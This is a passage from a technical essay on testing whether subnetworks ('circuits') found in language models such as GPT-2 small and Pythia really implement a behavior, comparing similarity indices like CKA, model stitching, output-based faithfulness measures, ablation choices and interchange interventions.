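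Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but weights each correlation by how much its direction contributes to the activations in one of the two representations. If each direction in the example is a single neuron, the weights are proportional to the standard deviations, 10 and 1. The score is 10/11, or 0.91, with weights from the full model, but 1 with weights from the subnetwork, which has no answer direction to weight. A circuit study that uses PWCCA should therefore take the weights from the full model.

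Normalized Procrustes similarity, at 0.995, falls between PWCCA and CKA because it weights each direction by its variance. The three indices ranked in the same order in Ding and colleagues' deletion tests on BERT.

Klabunde and colleagues also argue that an index should ignore exactly those changes that don't matter for the purpose at hand. Rotations matter in a circuit study, but every index so far ignores them. A researcher could skip the alignment and compute the direct difference, ‖X − Y‖² / ‖X‖². This would detect a reversed sign and, without centering, a constant shift. But it would not detect the narrow loss, because removing the answer direction changes the activations by only 1/101 of their total squared size.

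### Neighborhoods and narrow kernels

Another family of indices concentrates on small distances. CKA with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel replaces the inner product of two inputs with

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / ℓ)

Similarity is near 1 for pairs much closer together than the bandwidth ℓ and near 0 for pairs much farther apart.

The RBF CKA score depends heavily on the bandwidth ℓ. In the full model, the squared distance is 4 between prompts with the same template and different answers, and at least 400 between prompts with different templates. The subnetwork that lost the answer scores 0.9999 with ℓ = 400 and 0.84 with ℓ = 4. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) cites a theorem that RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth grows, which explains why studies with wide kernels have seen little difference between the two.

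A very narrow kernel creates a different problem, which is another form of the diagonal bias. If every prompt is similar only to itself, both Gram matrices are close to the identity matrix and CKA is close to 1 for any two representations.

Nearest-neighbor overlap uses only the order of the distances. For each prompt, it takes the k closest other prompts in each representation and computes the fraction that appear in both lists. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected overlap for unrelated representations of n prompts is k/(n − 1), regardless of the number of neurons. With ten neighbors and 1,024 prompts, this is about 1%.

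The index also limits the influence of outliers, because each prompt contributes one list of neighbors no matter how extreme its activations are. In the earlier example with five prompts and a shared outlier, CKA was 0.96. With k = 1, none of the four ordinary prompts has the same nearest neighbor in both runs, so the overlap is at most 0.2.

Nearest-neighbor overlap can also detect a narrow loss. Suppose the two-template example has 25 prompts for each combination of template and answer, and k = 24. In the full model, a prompt's neighbors are the other 24 with the same template and answer. In the subnetwork that lost the answer, all 49 other prompts with the same template are equally close, so choosing 24 of them at random gives an average overlap of 24/49, or 0.49.

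Neighbor overlap succeeds here only because the prompts don't differ in other ways. Suppose they also vary along 50 irrelevant directions, each with variance 2. Squared distances within a template then average about 200, with a standard deviation of 40. A difference in the answer adds only 4, so losing it barely changes which prompts are closest. Neighbor overlap is less dominated by the largest direction, but it can still fail to detect a small difference when the prompts differ in many other ways.

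Shi and colleagues also point out that any change to the distances that preserves their order leaves the neighbors the same, even if it lowers CKA. A high overlap between neighbors therefore establishes a weaker form of similarity than agreement between distances does.

Islam and colleagues combine kernels with nearest neighbors in manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA). Each prompt is given a similarity to its k nearest neighbors that declines with distance, and these similarities add up to a fixed total, which limits the effect of outliers. When all the neighbors have equal weight, MKA is approximately the neighbor overlap minus its chance level. In tests on artificial data, MKA varied less than CKA as the number of dimensions changed. It also stayed high when two clouds of points were moved apart without changing the shape of either, which lowered CKA. MKA therefore corrects a low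 score despite preserved structure, but the threat to circuit claims is a high score for a subnetwork that doesn't implement the behavior.

The table gives each index's score for both subnetworks in the two-template example, with 25 prompts for each combination. In CCA, a missing direction counts as a correlation of zero, and the weights for PWCCA come from the full model.

| Index | Ignores | Dominated by | Answer lost (fails) | Template lost (works) |
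|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, centered RSA | Rotation, overall scale, constant shifts | Squared variance | 0.99995 | 0.01 |
| Debiased CKA | Rotation, overall scale, constant shifts | Squared variance | 0.99995 | −0.0002 |
| Normalized Procrustes | Rotation, overall scale, constant shifts | Variance | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| PWCCA | Any invertible linear change to the subnetwork's activations | Standard deviation | 0.91 | 0.09 |
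| SVCCA | Directions below the variance cutoff, and the relative size of the rest | Number of large directions shared | 1 | 0 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear change | Number of directions shared | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RBF CKA, ℓ = 400 | Differences between very large distances | Large distances, as in linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| RBF CKA, ℓ = 4 | Differences between distances far above the bandwidth | Small distances | 0.84 | 0.39 |
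| Neighbor overlap, k = 24 | Everything except which prompts are closest | Close neighbors | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| MKA, k = 24 | Prompts outside the k nearest | Close neighbors | 0.33 | 0.33 |

No index in the table ranks the working subnetwork above the failing one. The indices that depend on variance score the failing one higher, and those that weight dimensions most evenly give both the same score.

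No index does best overall in tests on trained networks, either. Islam and colleagues ran a benchmark with six tests, such as whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy and whether an index can pick out networks trained on misleading shortcuts. MKA did best on image models, CKA clearly did best on two language models, and several neighbor-based indices tied on networks that process graphs. These results are a reason not to replace CKA because of one unfavorable example, although the benchmark compares complete networks, not circuits.

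### Model stitching

Unlike the indices above, model stitching takes the later layers into account. A researcher joins the first layers of one network (the sender) to the last layers of another (the receiver) with a small layer, usually a linear map, and trains only that layer. If the combined network performs about as well as the receiver, the receiver can use the sender's activations.

Stitching does better on the two-template example. A subnetwork that has lost the answer gives the same activations for "Mary" and "John", and no stitch can separate them. The stitched model's accuracy would therefore be 50%, despite a CKA of 0.99995.

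But the trained stitch can also make a failing subnetwork look successful. If ablation has shrunk the answer to 1% of its size or reversed its sign, a linear layer can restore it. The stitched network then gives the right names even though the subnetwork doesn't when run with the model's own weights.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) show in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that a stitch can greatly change the representation it receives. They trained stitches between layers of the same image classifier. When they stitched in the output of the last of eight blocks where the receiver expected the output of the first, the network kept essentially all its accuracy. A layer should at least be most similar to itself, but stitching identified the right layer only 64% of the time in these classifiers and 24% of the time in vision transformers. CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance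 identified it every time.

Training the stitch on the task produced activations unlike any the receiver normally gets, and a separate detector could often tell them from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Balogh and Jelasity recommend fitting the stitch to reproduce the receiver's usual activations, without using the task's labels. Stitches fitted this way always identified the right layer within a network.

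Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that stitching can succeed even when the two networks use entirely different information. They trained one network to classify plain patches of color and another to classify gray handwritten digits. They then stitched the color network into the digit network, training and testing the stitch only on color patches. The stitched network classified the patches with 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task.

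They also ran a test without a sender. They made random vectors to serve as class centers, added noise around each one, and stitched these artificial activations into a network trained on ImageNet. From the third block onward, accuracy was at least 96.6%, compared with the network's 76.1% on real photographs. In another test, they stitched a network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers.

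Smith and colleagues attribute these results to clustering. If the sender puts each class in its own cluster, the stitch only has to move each cluster to a place the receiver assigns to the desired class. Accuracy fell when they added more noise to the artificial clusters.

The same thing could happen in a circuit study with confounded prompts. If "Mary" is always the answer in one template and "John" in the other, a stitch can translate the template into the answer, so a subnetwork that represents only the template would pass the stitching test.

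Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address this by also testing for input changes that barely affect the sender. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations are almost the same as for the original. The receiver may respond to the resulting image very differently than to the original. They train the stitch on these images, with the receiver's own response to them as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If the two networks are insensitive to different changes, the stitch learns from responses that don't carry over to ordinary images, and the agreement falls.

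They tested the method on a sender that had learned to classify photographs from added colored pixels and a receiver trained on the photographs alone. Ordinary stitching found high similarity in the deep layers, whether the stitch's target was the correct label, the receiver's output or its activations. With the artificial images, similarity fell to chance when the target was the receiver's output or activations, but not when it was the correct label, because the receiver's own responses then played no part in the training.

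Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check the method against. Adjusting noise by small steps is also harder with text because text consists of separate tokens. In a circuit study, a researcher could instead look for pairs of existing prompts that the subnetwork represents almost identically but the full model answers differently. In the two-template example, every "Mary" prompt forms such a pair with a "John" prompt in the same template.

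Testing a subnetwork against its full model doesn't require a trainable stitching layer, because the model's later layers already accept activations from that site. The test can run those layers directly on the subnetwork's activations, so no trained layer can repair or translate them first.

### The information missing from the activations

Like CKA, all the indices in the table use only X and Y, the activations of the full model and the subnetwork. These activations don't show which differences between prompts the later layers use.

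Suppose X and Y come from the subnetwork that lost the answer, but the later layers read the template direction instead of the answer direction, as they might if the behavior under study were choosing the punctuation that suits each template. The subnetwork now performs the behavior perfectly. The activations at the site haven't changed, so linear CKA is still 0.99995, CCA is still 0.5 and neighbor overlap is still 0.49.

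The same pair of matrices is therefore compatible with both complete success and complete failure. A new index could weight the directions differently, but it would still give both cases the same score. To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs either the later layers' weights or their output when run on Y.

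## Testing a subnetwork by what it outputs

A subnetwork can have a CKA at or near 1 even if it has lost the answer direction, had every sign reversed, or had its later heads ablated. Running the later layers and testing the output detects all three problems, which no similarity index could do.

A single output score can still be misleading. Wang and colleagues found this with their 26-head circuit for the Mary and John task, so they judged the circuit by three criteria: faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

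### Three criteria for one circuit

Wang and colleagues run a subnetwork C with the rest of the full model M mean-ablated, and call the resulting average logit difference F(C). They measure faithfulness by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which was 0.46 for their circuit, compared with an F(M) of 3.56.

A small gap doesn't show that the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical groups of components, C₁ and C₂, either of which can produce the answer alone. C₁ is then perfectly faithful, but it accounts for only half of the mechanism. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which copy the correct name into the final position, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, although only four of them had closely resembled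 name movers before the ablation.

Completeness is meant to expose missing backups. The researchers remove the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model, and compare what is left:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

This gap should be small for every K within the circuit. In the example with two groups, removing C₁ from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty but the model with a working C₂, so the gap is large. A CKA score from a single run can't reveal this problem because it compares the circuit with an intact model, in which the backups may contribute very little.

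The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which built up K one head at a time to maximize the gap, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. Removing some sets of heads therefore affects the circuit and the full model very differently.

A simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's logit had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so by that criterion alone it was better than the proposed circuit. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

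Minimality guards against the opposite mistake, including heads that do nothing for the behavior. CKA gives no protection here, since extra heads tend to raise the score. For each head v, the researchers looked for a set K that makes v's contribution visible:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

They need K because a backup head may appear useless until the heads it replaces are removed. Every head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, or about 0.04. This is a low bar, especially because the researchers could choose a favorable K for each head.

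### Matching the whole output distribution

The logit difference compares only two words. To compare all of the model's predictions, researchers often use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's probabilities and the subnetwork's:

KL = Σₜ p_M(t) ln(p_M(t) / p_C(t))

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and the result is 0 only if the two distributions are identical.

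GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49%. Suppose that on one prompt it gives "Mary" 49%, "John" 1.4% and all other words 49.6%, while a subnetwork gives them 7%, 0.2% and 92.8%. "Mary" is 35 times as probable as "John" in both, so the logit difference is the same and the faithfulness ratio is 1. But the KL divergence is at least 0.67. For comparison, if the full model gave a word 100%, a divergence of 0.67 would mean that the subnetwork gave it 51%. Zero-ablating a component with a constant output can distort the output probabilities in this way without changing CKA.

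KL divergence can also miss the loss of a behavior. If the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 2% and "John" 0.1%, and the subnetwork swaps these probabilities, the divergence is only 0.057 even though the subnetwork now prefers "John". KL weights each word by the full model's probability, much as CKA weights each direction by its squared variance, so losing a narrow behavior can change either score too little to notice. KL is needed to test whether a subnetwork preserves the model's predictions in general, but testing the choice between two names requires the logit difference.

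A working circuit can also do well on accuracy but less well on KL divergence. The 75 copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept 84–98% of their models' accuracy on average, depending on the model, but their KL divergences ranged from 0.21 to 0.71. Accuracy depends only on which word the circuit ranks first, so a circuit can be much less confident than the model and still score well.

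### Two areas under the faithfulness curve

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want to find the components that help the model give the right answer. Others want every component that affects the answer, including those that make it worse. The MIB benchmark has a separate measure for each goal. Both apply to a method for finding circuits, which can usually produce circuits of any size. Let f(k) be the faithfulness ratio of the method's circuit when it contains a fraction k of the model's connections. Then

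CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.3 at nearly every size, its CPR would be about 1.3, which looks better than the full model. Its CMD would be about 0.3, the same as for circuits with a faithfulness of 0.7. CMD is therefore more relevant to claims about how the full model works.

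Mueller and colleagues estimate both areas from ten circuit sizes, between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. The table shows CMD on the Mary and John task for four ways of choosing a circuit.

| How the method chooses | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections at random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Connections by similarity of activations | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
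| Whole components by estimated effect on the output | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Connections by estimated effect on the output | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The last two rows use versions of EAP-IG, the gradient method from the copying study. The random scores are close to the worst a method would get if its circuits did nothing until they included the whole model. In that case, the ratio would stay at 0 up to half the connections and then rise in a straight line to 1, giving an area of 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75.

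The second row gives evidence on how well similarity identifies circuits. The method, information flow routes, keeps a connection when one component's output closely resembles the next component's input. It compares activations within one run instead of using CKA to compare two runs. On this task it did better than chance in GPT-2 small, barely better in Qwen, and worse in Gemma and Llama. It beat chance on most of the other tasks. Methods that estimate each connection's effect on the output did far better.

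A low CMD is weak evidence about small circuits, because the integral weights all circuit sizes equally. Circuits with at least 20% of the connections make up 80% of the range it covers. If a method's circuits failed completely up to 2% of the connections and matched the model perfectly from 5% on, its CMD would be about 0.03, the same as the best GPT-2 score in the table. A researcher who proposes one small circuit therefore has to report the ratio for that circuit.

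Newer methods have matched or improved on the benchmark's strongest baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the results of a competition on MIB. An entry by Nikankin and colleagues had especially good CMD scores, and the organizers suggest that leaving out components with inconsistent effects may have helped. A combination of several methods by Mondorf and colleagues had the best CPR scores, but no entry was best on both measures.

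### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

MIB ranks methods, but a researcher with one circuit needs to know whether that circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence** means that the circuit preserves the behavior. On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to have the higher score.
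- **Independence** means that the behavior is located in the circuit. Once the researchers remove the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's. The test uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, the statistic behind CKA, but applies it to scores on the task instead of activations.
- **Minimality** means that every connection matters. The researchers add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of its connections. A connection in the original circuit should matter more than that.

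The tests were applied to six published circuits. Two come from tiny transformers compiled to carry out a known algorithm, so the correct circuit is certain. The other four come from trained models and include the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The documentation circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function. The year circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

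| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" characters (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass the tests. None of the circuits from trained models passed all three, and the two from GPT-2 small, the largest of the models, failed each of them.

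The equivalence test is too strict about small, consistent errors and too lenient about large errors that cancel out. It fails a circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt, but passes one whose logit difference is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no problem in the data, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real one.

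Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the Mary and John circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. This minimality result for the Mary and John circuit doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that every head contributed, because the tests were different. Wang and colleagues tested heads and searched for conditions in which each one mattered, whereas Shi and colleagues tested connections in the circuit as it stood.

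Shi and colleagues also compared the trained models' circuits with random ones, which they built from paths running from input to output to avoid disconnected subgraphs. The Mary-and-John and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. These circuits fall short of the ideal, but they are far from arbitrary.

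The results of removing a circuit were harder to interpret. In all four cases, removing the circuit did more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections from the rest of the model. But when the researchers took replacement activations from another prompt, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the Mary and John circuit or the year circuit. This could happen if the remaining components push the output toward the wrong answer, leaving it further from normal than if they had been removed too. The effect disappeared when the researchers set the activations to zero instead (zero ablation). A large drop after removing a circuit therefore does not by itself show that the circuit contains the whole mechanism.

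### Overlap with a known circuit

Researchers who already trust one circuit for a task can check a new one by counting the components the two share. Like CKA, this overlap measures resemblance rather than behavior, and Hanna and colleagues show that it can be high when the behavior is absent. They found circuits in GPT-2 small with edge attribution patching (EAP), a simpler relative of EAP-IG. The smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit had 0% faithfulness. For the year task, the smallest circuit that met the same condition had 51% faithfulness.

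A single missing connection can cause such a failure. In a task where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb, the EAP circuit with about 250 connections overlapped more with a circuit found by exact ablation than the EAP-IG circuit did. But only the EAP-IG circuit was faithful, probably because the EAP circuit lacked the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP.

Hanna and colleagues also ran circuits on one another's tasks. Across pairs of tasks, component overlap correlated with faithfulness at 0.86, but moderate overlap was a poor guide to faithfulness. The circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for matching a capital to its country shared 58% of the components found in either. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.20 on categories. Overlap and CKA are the same in both directions, so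 neither can show that one circuit can perform the other's task but not the reverse.

### How the ablation changes the score

Output tests depend on choices that a circuit claim often leaves open. Miller and colleagues retested the Mary and John circuit and found several that changed its score:

- Replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
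- Ablating a component at every token position gave lower scores than respecting the positions named in the circuit.
- Computing the averages from more prompts gave higher scores.
- Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The version closest to the original claim, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100%.

The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.4. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 1.7/2.05, or 83%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 400%, which average to 238%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which is less sensitive to prompts on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

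The average also hides failures on individual prompts. A circuit that doubles the logit difference on half the prompts and reduces it to zero on the rest has an average score of 100%. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the Mary and John circuit varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

The ablation used to find a circuit also matters. In MIB, where every evaluation inserts activations from another prompt, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 small when it chose connections using the same kind of replacement and 0.29 when it used averages. The copying circuits, which researchers found with resample ablation, show the same dependence. Their average accuracy ranged from 42% to 96% across the five models with resample ablation and from 14% to 68% with mean ablation. With zero ablation, the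 circuits in the three largest models fell to near chance.

These drops don't prove that the circuits are wrong. Zero ablation can remove a constant signal that resampling preserves and that the circuit was never required to compute, as in the tiny transformer that tracks the proportion of "x" characters. A claim about a circuit is therefore incomplete without the type of ablation used to test it.

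### Keeping connections the circuit doesn't include

Researchers also have to decide what counts as part of the circuit during the test. In an edge-level test, only the selected connections carry their normal activations. In a source-level test, every component with at least one selected connection keeps all of its outgoing connections.

The difference can be large. Pythia-1.4B has 80,581 connections from 409 sources, including the embedding, so selecting a single connection in a source-level test preserves about 197 on average. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the two tests on the core of connections common to all five word-frequency conditions. Across models, the core's accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 at the edge level and from 0.51 to 0.99 at the source level. Source-level accuracy was higher by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. A source-level test alone would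 therefore have made the largest model's core look almost perfect, even though it fails on most prompts.

The edge-level test isn't always harder to pass. For the Mary and John circuit, Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they kept only the selected connections, possibly because some of the others reduce the logit difference. The test should match the claim, so if a researcher claims that particular connections implement a behavior, the test should keep only those connections.

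### Errors that cancel

A subnetwork can also get the right score because the parts it leaves out happen to cancel. Suppose three heads add 3, 3 and −3 to the logit difference, so the full model's total is 3. A subnetwork with only the first head, or only the second, also reaches 3. Both have a faithfulness ratio of 1 if the empty circuit scores 0. Yet ablating any one of the three heads in the full model would change the logit difference by 3, so neither subnetwork accounts for how the model reaches its answer.

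GPT-2 small has opposing heads of this kind. A search over more components has more chances to find a set whose removal has effects that cancel out, especially if it selects circuits only for their size and output.

Ablating random subsets of the omitted parts, instead of all of them at once, can detect cancellation. If those parts don't matter, the output should stay the same whichever subset is missing. In the example with three heads, ablating only the second reduces the logit difference from 3 to 0, which reveals the cancellation. Searching for the most damaging subset is a stricter test, but it can make a good circuit fail by exploiting noise in individual prompts. Using the same subset for a whole batch of prompts makes this less likely.

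The final normalization can hide missing computation in another way. Before the readout, the model rescales the final vector to a roughly constant length. If the full model's vector has length 10 and a component of 1 along the answer direction, that component becomes 0.1 when the length is scaled to 1. A subnetwork that writes only 0.3 along the answer direction, in a vector of length 3, also ends up with 0.1 and so has the same logit difference. Applying the full model's scaling factors to the subnetwork's run prevents this.

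### Familiar prompts and new ones

An output test covers only the prompts it includes. If every prompt has the form "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to", a subnetwork that copied the first name would always be right, but it would fail whenever the sentence began with "John and Mary". Wang and colleagues included both orders, which rules out this shortcut. Even so, Miller and colleagues found that the circuit was consistently more faithful when the repeated name came first.

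Friedman and colleagues (2023) found that simplified versions of a model can match it on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones. Hanna and colleagues cite them on the danger of studying an unfaithful simplification. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the Mary and John circuit can also fail systematically on some ordinary inputs.

A faithful circuit should also reproduce the full model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the middle of each prompt that repeats the correct name, such as a remark about Mary's day, so that both names occur twice. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary ones. A subnetwork that answered all the altered prompts correctly would represent the model less accurately, even though it performed the task better. Wang and colleagues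 left the study of the circuit's behavior on these prompts for future work.

### Many subnetworks with the same output

Better prompts and stricter ablations rule out more subnetworks, but several can still remain. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on Boolean functions and enumerated every possible explanation. They found multiple circuits that made no errors, and the number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues extend these findings to language models.

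The copying circuits show the same thing in Pythia. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search on new prompts from the same frequency band, as few as 21% of the connections in the 1.4B model appeared in all three resulting circuits. Yet each circuit's accuracy on the others' prompts was between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on its own. They conclude that the search samples from a set of interchangeable circuits, and they recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

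A method that finds circuits with better output scores may also not be better at finding the right connections. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a specific circuit for the Mary and John task, so the true connections were known. The best connection-based method in the CMD table ranked a true connection above a false one 71% of the time. EAP with mean ablation did so 78% of the time, although its CMD on the same task was worse in all four language models. This comparison is only suggestive because the CMD scores and the ranking results come from different models.

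Testing more inputs can't always reveal which procedure a subnetwork uses. The formulas a + b − 2ab and |a − b| both give 1 when two binary digits differ and 0 when they match. Testing them on other numbers can tell them apart, since for a = b = 2 the first gives −4 and the second gives 0. But |a − b| and max(a, b) − min(a, b) give the same output for every input, even though one procedure subtracts and drops the sign while the other sorts the numbers first. An output test can establish that a subnetwork is sufficient for a behavior on the tested inputs, under a stated ablation. To find out whether the subnetwork reaches the answer by the same steps as the full model, a researcher has to intervene on those steps.

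## Testing a subnetwork by intervening on its internals

In Wang and colleagues' account of the Mary and John task, four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small send the name mover heads a signal about the repeated name. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this signal as mostly positional, meaning that it steers attention away from the first or the second name, whichever occurs twice. A signal that carried the name itself could produce the same answers. To tell these mechanisms apart, a researcher has to change the signal and see how the output changes.

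### Swapping one variable between two prompts

An interchange intervention replaces activations from one prompt, the base, with activations from another, the source. For example, the base prompt could be "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to", which repeats the second name, and the source prompt could be "Nora and Gary went to the shop; Nora gave a drink to", which repeats the first.

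1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the activation at the last token after layer 8, between the heads that send the signal and the name movers.
2. Run the model on the base prompt, but replace the activation at that site with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and record which of the base prompt's names gets the higher logit.
4. Make the same change in the hypothesized algorithm. If the first name is now the one to avoid, the algorithm outputs "John".

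If the signal is positional, the model should switch from "Mary" to "John", even though "John" is wrong for the base prompt and doesn't appear in the source. If the signal instead carried the name "Nora", the swap would not systematically favor "John" over "Mary".

A researcher can also swap a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. For a direction v of length 1,

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

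Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

Makelov and colleagues swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names. They chose the direction to swap with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues that uses gradient descent to look for a direction whose swap has the predicted effect. Swapping that direction after layer 8 made GPT-2 small choose the other name 74.8% of the time. It lowered the logit difference by 140.7% on average, which would turn a difference of 3.5 into about −1.4.

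The same test detects the failing subnetwork in the two-template example. If we write each activation as (template, answer), the base prompt is at (10, 1) and the source prompt is at (−10, −1). In the full model, replacing the base's answer coordinate with the source's gives (10, −1), and the output changes from "Mary" to "John" as predicted. In the subnetwork that lost the answer, the two activations are (10, 0) and (−10, 0), so the swap changes nothing. The table covers pairs of prompts with different answers.

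| Network | CKA with the full model | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 100% |
| Answer direction lost | 0.99995 | 50% |
| Every sign reversed | 1 | 0% |
| Template direction lost | 0.01 | 100% |

The subnetwork without the answer gets 50% because it always outputs the same name, which is the predicted one for half the pairs. Checking the outputs alone would also catch both failing networks. The swap adds evidence about where the answer is and what form it takes, and it can reject a subnetwork that produces the right names using some other variable. The researcher has to make the swap while the rest of the model is ablated, because a swap in the intact model doesn't test the subnetwork on its own.

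### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Causal abstraction extends the idea from one variable to a whole algorithm. Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks from earlier work on causal models, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise version. The algorithm is a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones. An alignment map φ converts a layer's activations to new coordinates without losing information, and each variable gets its own block of coordinates. To intervene on a variable, one applies φ, overwrites the variable's block with its value from another run, and applies φ⁻¹ to recover ordinary activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every such intervention, including on several variables at once, has the same effect on the network's output as the corresponding intervention has on the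 algorithm's. Swapping one direction is the case in which φ is a rotation and the block has a single coordinate.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true. Suppose that only the position of the repeated name matters at the site after layer 8. Replacing the activation there in the Mary and John prompt with the one from "Gary and Tom went to the shop; Tom gave a drink to" should then leave the model's answer as "Mary", because the second name is the repeated one in both prompts. Components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can take their activations from any prompt. The method makes such replacements throughout the network and measures how much of the original performance remains.

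An interchange intervention checks that a variable has its predicted effect, while causal scrubbing checks that nothing else affects the behavior. However, vague hypotheses can pass scrubbing too easily. A hypothesis that treats every detail of the prompt as relevant permits no swaps between different prompts, so it passes automatically.

Unlike CKA, both methods treat two activations as interchangeable if the later layers produce the same output from them, however far apart the activations are. In the two-template example, (10, 1) and (−10, 1) are interchangeable for the choice of name, although they differ along the direction that dominates CKA.

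### Swapping words of different frequency

Bayat Makou and colleagues used interchange interventions in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* to test whether Pythia models represent common and rare words in a compatible form. They took the whole residual stream at the last token of one copying prompt and inserted it into the model's run on another prompt. A swap succeeded if the model then output the first prompt's target word. The table gives accuracy at the layer where it was highest, with layers numbered from 0.

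| Model | Best layer | Last layer | Same frequency band | Different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 5 | 5 | 0.466 | 0.466 |
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 11 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Pythia-410M | 23 | 23 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Pythia-1B | 13 | 15 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 21 | 23 | 0.968 | 0.972 |

In the four larger models, accuracy was at least 0.94 for every pair of different bands. The smallest model's low accuracy reflects its weakness at the task, since each model's best swaps succeeded about as often as the model answered correctly without intervention.

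The swap in layers 0 to 2 serves as a control. Accuracy there was zero even within a band, presumably because the target word had not yet reached the last position. Because the intervention can fail, its success in later layers is informative.

The swap result is less informative about how the models copy. In three of the five models, the best layer is the last one, where replacing the whole vector comes close to replacing the answer itself, so high accuracy is expected for almost any mechanism. The researchers also made the swaps in the complete models, so the result supports a shared format across frequency bands but doesn't test the 75 extracted circuits.

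### A swap that works through a dormant pathway

Swapping one direction instead of a whole vector gives a more specific result, but it can mislead. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

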